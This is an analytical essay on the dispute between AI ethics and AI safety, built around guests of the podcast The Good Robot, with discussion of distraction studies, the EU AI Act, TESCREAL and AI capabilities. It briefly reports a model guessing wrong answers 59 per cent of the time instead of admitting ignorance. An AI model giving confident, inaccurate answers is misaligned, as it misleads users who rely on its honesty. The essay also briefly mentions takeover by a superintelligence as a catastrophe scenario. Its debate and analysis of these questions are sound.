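The best test of the distraction claim so far comes from three experiments by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

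Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

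The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
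|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which the distraction claim predicts, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third experiment, whose published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

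This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the competition for scarce resources. A participant can rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has a limited number of days. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

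### Funding and legislation

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the distraction argument "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute. They argue that ChatGPT probably caused both the boom in investment and the fear of extinction, so the fear need not have caused the boom. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This suggests that extinction had not taken over the legislative agenda, at least in California.

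Funding for work on present harms did not stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Nobody knows how much the group would have received without the pause letter.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. They may be right, but such an agenda also affects which experts governments invite and listen to. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some real trade-offs, for instance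 if removing biased material from training data did nothing to reduce existential risk.

### The American elections of 2026

AI had become a campaign issue in the United States by the midterm elections of November 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, whereas the group had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count covers more than AI, but the increase is too large to be explained by generous counting. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Other candidates called for pauses on data centres, promised to protect children, attacked the use of AI to deny people health care,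 or warned of AI's dangers more generally.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that went far beyond the 2023 letter. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill had not become law when *Reason* magazine criticised it in November as a threat to existing AI systems.

Three years of warnings about extinction had therefore not kept present harms out of politics. Nobody can tell from an election what would have happened without the warnings, and campaign advertisements may not lead to laws. But candidates would probably not have spent so much on advertisements about data centres and the cost of living if talk of extinction distracted people as much as the critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation. They argue that messages about extinction have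 not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

The present harms that did well in the campaign were those that many voters could imagine happening to them. The main themes Tech Oversight lists do not include biased policing, the wages of Kenyan content reviewers or suspicion of Chinese American scientists. These issues are much closer to what the hosts mean by unequal harm, and they have to compete for attention with worries about household bills as well as fears of extinction.

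## Where the podcast stands between AI ethics and AI safety

*The Good Robot* belongs to AI ethics, judging by its guests. Between November 2023 and November 2024, according to the episode descriptions on Chartable, the hosts interviewed a co-founder of a solidarity union at Apple, a scholar of the technology used to persecute Uyghurs in China, and a computer scientist who helped build a tool for "poisoning" the data that image generators learn from. In the first half of 2026, guests discussed microscopes that people can repair locally and the Navajo women who made early semiconductors. None of these descriptions mentions a guest who argues that AI could cause human extinction. Someone may have said so in passing, but listeners have mostly heard the idea from people who object to it, such as Schuster and Woods.

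### The argument about hype

In their February 2024 episode, Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna discussed hype, which might explain why so many people find extinction by AI plausible. They said very little about extinction itself.

On The Good Robot, Hanna defined hype as excitement about a set of tools, driven by the fear of being left behind while everyone else adopts them and modernises. She distinguished it from bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk without regard for the truth, and from snake oil, which is meant to fool the customer. People who hype a product mainly want to sell it, but they may also believe in it, or "get high on their own supply", as Hanna put it.

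By this definition, hype can be true. A sales pitch can play on the fear of missing out and still describe the product accurately. Calling a claim hype therefore gives readers a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false.

Drage asked each guest for two overhyped technologies. Bender's first was the use of large language models to produce synthetic text. She did not object to language modelling itself. In speech recognition, spelling correction and machine translation, the model picks a likely string of words from candidates that ultimately come from something a person said or wrote. A chatbot's output is "nobody's ideas, not anybody's meaning", she said, "and that is useless". Her second choice was technology that offers convenience or safety in return for surveillance, such as front-door cameras that share footage with the police. She thought nobody should use it. Drage replied,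 "We love a moratorium on the good robot," though this one had a very different target from the pause letter's.

Hanna chose image generators, whose developers took artists' work without permission and trained on collections that included child sexual abuse material. The same artists then have to compete with the generated images for jobs. She also chose school software that monitors children and is used in place of teachers and social support.

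Both guests would drop the term "artificial intelligence". Bender wanted people to say exactly what they had built and what it automates, for example "probabilistic automation" or a classification system. Hanna's joking alternative was "linear algebra built on your stolen tweets". The proposal would help a job applicant find out that the "AI" rejecting her is a crude filter. It would help much less with a system that writes software and acts on the internet, because "probabilistic automation" doesn't describe what such a system can do.

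Hanna also thought governments were too soft on the big technology companies. She mentioned Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit, President Biden, and Senator Chuck Schumer's meetings on AI, and said that states were "really hands off" and wanted to be the companies' partners. She did not say that governments had discussed the wrong dangers at the summit. She preferred the enforcement work of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Lina Khan, along with mass campaigns.

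Bender and Hanna deal with extinction more directly in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that AI's "boosters", who promise abundance, and its "doomers", who fear catastrophe, are alike because both assume that the technology is immensely powerful. But a shared assumption can be true. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agree that splitting atoms releases a lot of energy, and the opponents aren't promoting reactors by saying so. The argument depends on whether AI is as powerful as both groups think.

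### What the systems can do

The evidence from 2026 counts heavily against the word "useless". In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces that work by far more than half. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

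Bender could reply that the model's text is trustworthy only because experts can check an attack on a signature scheme. That is a good reason to insist on checking, but it does little to defend the word "useless", since text that was supposedly nobody's idea helped defeat a scheme that human experts had failed to break.

Her criticism holds up better where people cannot easily check. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the world's strongest models, at its highest effort setting. When the model could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59 per cent of the time instead of admitting that it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4 per cent of the time in the firm's October results, so the problem is not inherent to synthetic text.

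Evidence of what AI can do settles only part of the argument about harm. The attack on HAWK makes it hard to dismiss warnings about AI-assisted hacking as marketing, but it is not evidence of whether a model would pursue its own aims or how likely extinction is. The attack may even have protected people, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. A highly capable image generator can still take away illustrators' livelihoods, and a system that works badly can also do serious damage.

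Sarah Myers West gave an example of the last kind in The Good Robot episode *The EU AI Act Part 2*. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops, and staff asked people to leave or called the police because the software had flagged them. She said the system discriminated against communities of colour and made more errors for women, and that the company had barely tested it. Regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

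### Power, rights and regulation

West appeared with Amba Kak, her co-director at the AI Now Institute. They recorded the interview in January 2024, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act.

Kak particularly disliked the saying that technology moves too fast for the law. West pointed out that the Rite Aid case relied on a 1914 federal statute. McInerney liked this approach and suggested using false advertising laws, since new legislation for everything related to AI might make AI seem more exceptional than it is. But old laws mostly work after somebody has been hurt, so they cannot help with a disaster that kills everyone. West also wanted clear prohibitions because regulators were "trying to fix so many things after the fact". For 2024, Kak wanted a ban on emotion recognition and on biometric technology in workplaces, policing and migration.

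West traced today's AI to the surveillance business model of the internet, which gave a few companies control of the data, computing power and skilled staff that large systems need. She wanted competition policy to reduce that power and stop a "race to the bottom". Someone in AI safety could share her dislike of the race and still worry about her remedy. Ord, for instance, thinks competition between the largest companies encourages risky releases, and weakening the leaders could leave more laboratories competing. Much would depend on the policy, since stopping a cloud provider from favouring its own models is very different from splitting one AI laboratory into two.

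Daniel Leufer and Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights organisation Access Now had a more basic objection to the AI Act. In The Good Robot's *The EU AI Act Part 1*, recorded in February 2024, Leufer contrasted it with the EU's data protection law, which gives people rights over their personal data however trivial the use. The AI Act ties most of its duties to listed categories of risk. Leufer said this misses harm that depends on context or comes from combining apparently harmless systems.

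He was especially angry about a loophole that lets developers decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. He said the European Parliament's own lawyers had called it unworkable, but it stayed in. The Act adopted in 2024 limits the loophole by excluding systems that profile individuals. Rodelli exaggerated when she said that police and migration authorities would leave "no trace whatsoever" of their AI systems. The Act makes them register many high-risk systems, but in a part of the database closed to the public. Her complaint that the public cannot hold them to account is still valid.

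Rodelli also said that a risk-based law determines "who is at risk, and who is worthy of protections". McInerney had raised a similar question about existential risk in the Schuster and Woods episode. Access Now's campaign against emotion recognition shows what asking this question can achieve. Policymakers kept telling Leufer's coalition that the technology would help autistic people understand others' feelings. The coalition consulted organisations representing autistic people, who did not want it and considered the idea ableist. Resistance in the Parliament faded and members backed a ban, although Leufer thought the final text fell short. Starting with the people affected is harder when the risk is extinction, which nobody has experienced.

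Both camps had an interest in the Act covering general-purpose models, because an exemption would have been equally bad for people worried about biased products built on these models and people worried about losing control of them. Kak described an "almost entire" U-turn in late 2023 over whether to regulate the models at all, on the grounds that rules would hurt European competitiveness. Drage blamed lobbying by the French company Mistral, which she said Microsoft had then bought, though Microsoft had only invested in it. The adopted Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on the most capable.

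### The TESCREAL label

Émile Torres, who criticised the pause letter, and Timnit Gebru, who runs the institute where Hanna works, use the name TESCREAL for the ideas they see behind the race to build advanced AI. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists share nearly the same hope of settling space and creating new kinds of posthuman mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, and effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.

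Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds the TESCREAL label somewhat useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both believe that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know about these shared beliefs will struggle to follow the quarrel. The sensible part of the argument about boosters and doomers also concerns these shared beliefs.

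Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Drage's pairing of transhumanism with existential risk has the same weakness. Brennan also thinks much of Torres's evidence consists of strange thought experiments, which are normal in moral philosophy and which hardly anyone acts on. The people Torres criticises mostly raise money, talk to governments and try to persuade influential people, as social movements do.

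Brennan goes too far in claiming that the real disagreement is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". If AI had a one in three chance of killing everyone within 30 years, people with almost any moral view would make preventing that a priority. If the chance were one in 100,000, whether someone would spend billions on prevention could depend on how much they value future people. But Brennan is right that we can't work out which probability is correct from a group's beliefs about posthumans.

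### Neighbours and attempts to join the camps

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is downstairs from the hosts' own centre. Maurice Chiodo, who works there, also co-founded a project on ethics in mathematics, according to *Maurice Chiodo*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. He did not discuss extinction by AI on The Good Robot, but several of his arguments apply to it.

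One example was about dangerous knowledge. Chiodo said that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg thought an atomic bomb needed several tons of uranium because he had used the wrong model, while the Allies worked with a figure of about 60 kilograms. Six pages of mathematics, simple enough for a second-year student today, would have corrected the mistake. Leaving those pages in Berlin in 1941 would therefore have been an ethically significant act, whatever their author intended. Historians still argue about what Heisenberg knew, but the point doesn't depend on the answer. It also applies to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a powerful AI model.

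Chiodo guessed that only 10 to 15 per cent of mathematicians reject the attitude that they just do the mathematics and the rest is somebody else's problem. He partly blamed years of exercises in which students compute something without being asked whether they should. Bender's research group tries to prepare students for this by asking them to decide on their personal red lines before they take a job in the industry, and by discussing how whistleblowing works. Companies depend on employees' silence whether they are hiding a dangerous model or a biased product.

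Chiodo also points out that a bad calculation in physics shows up when the bridge falls down, but nobody can find out whether a prisoner who was refused bail would have reoffended. People can therefore trust a number more than they should. He was talking about software used in courts, but estimates of existential risk, such as Ord's one in ten for AI, are even harder to test and deserve the same suspicion.

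McInerney has looked for common ground in the history of technology. She told Kak and West that she was organising a Cambridge conference on what people compare AI to, such as nuclear weapons, and mentioned a researcher who studies technologies that societies chose not to pursue. The pause letter's signatories used the same kind of precedent. The subtitle of the hosts' book *Reprogram* nevertheless emphasises companies, much as AI Now does.

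*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is one of the most developed attempts to connect the two sets of concerns. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and the loss of rights gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Present harms are then part of the route to an existential catastrophe, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also argue. The theory is coherent, but its hardest step is explaining why AI would make the damage irreversible, since societies have lived with severe oppression and distrust for centuries without permanently collapsing.

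AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two fields, which suggests that the connection depends on a few people. These figures cover only co-authorship at technical conferences, so they miss most of the philosophers, lawyers and campaigners who appear on *The Good Robot*.

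Sneha Revanur, one of the podcast's first guests, has become such a person in politics. When she appeared in June 2021, The Good Robot introduced her as the founder of Encode Justice, which campaigned for civil rights and democracy. She later discussed the "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety in the Future of Life Institute's *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*. In 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that her group wanted to "build power for the cause of AI safety". Encode's *how a small team helped pass America’s AI safety laws* lists AI safety researchers, Hollywood actors, bereaved mothers and socially conservative family groups among its allies. These allies can campaign for the same law even if they disagree about how likely AI is to end the world.
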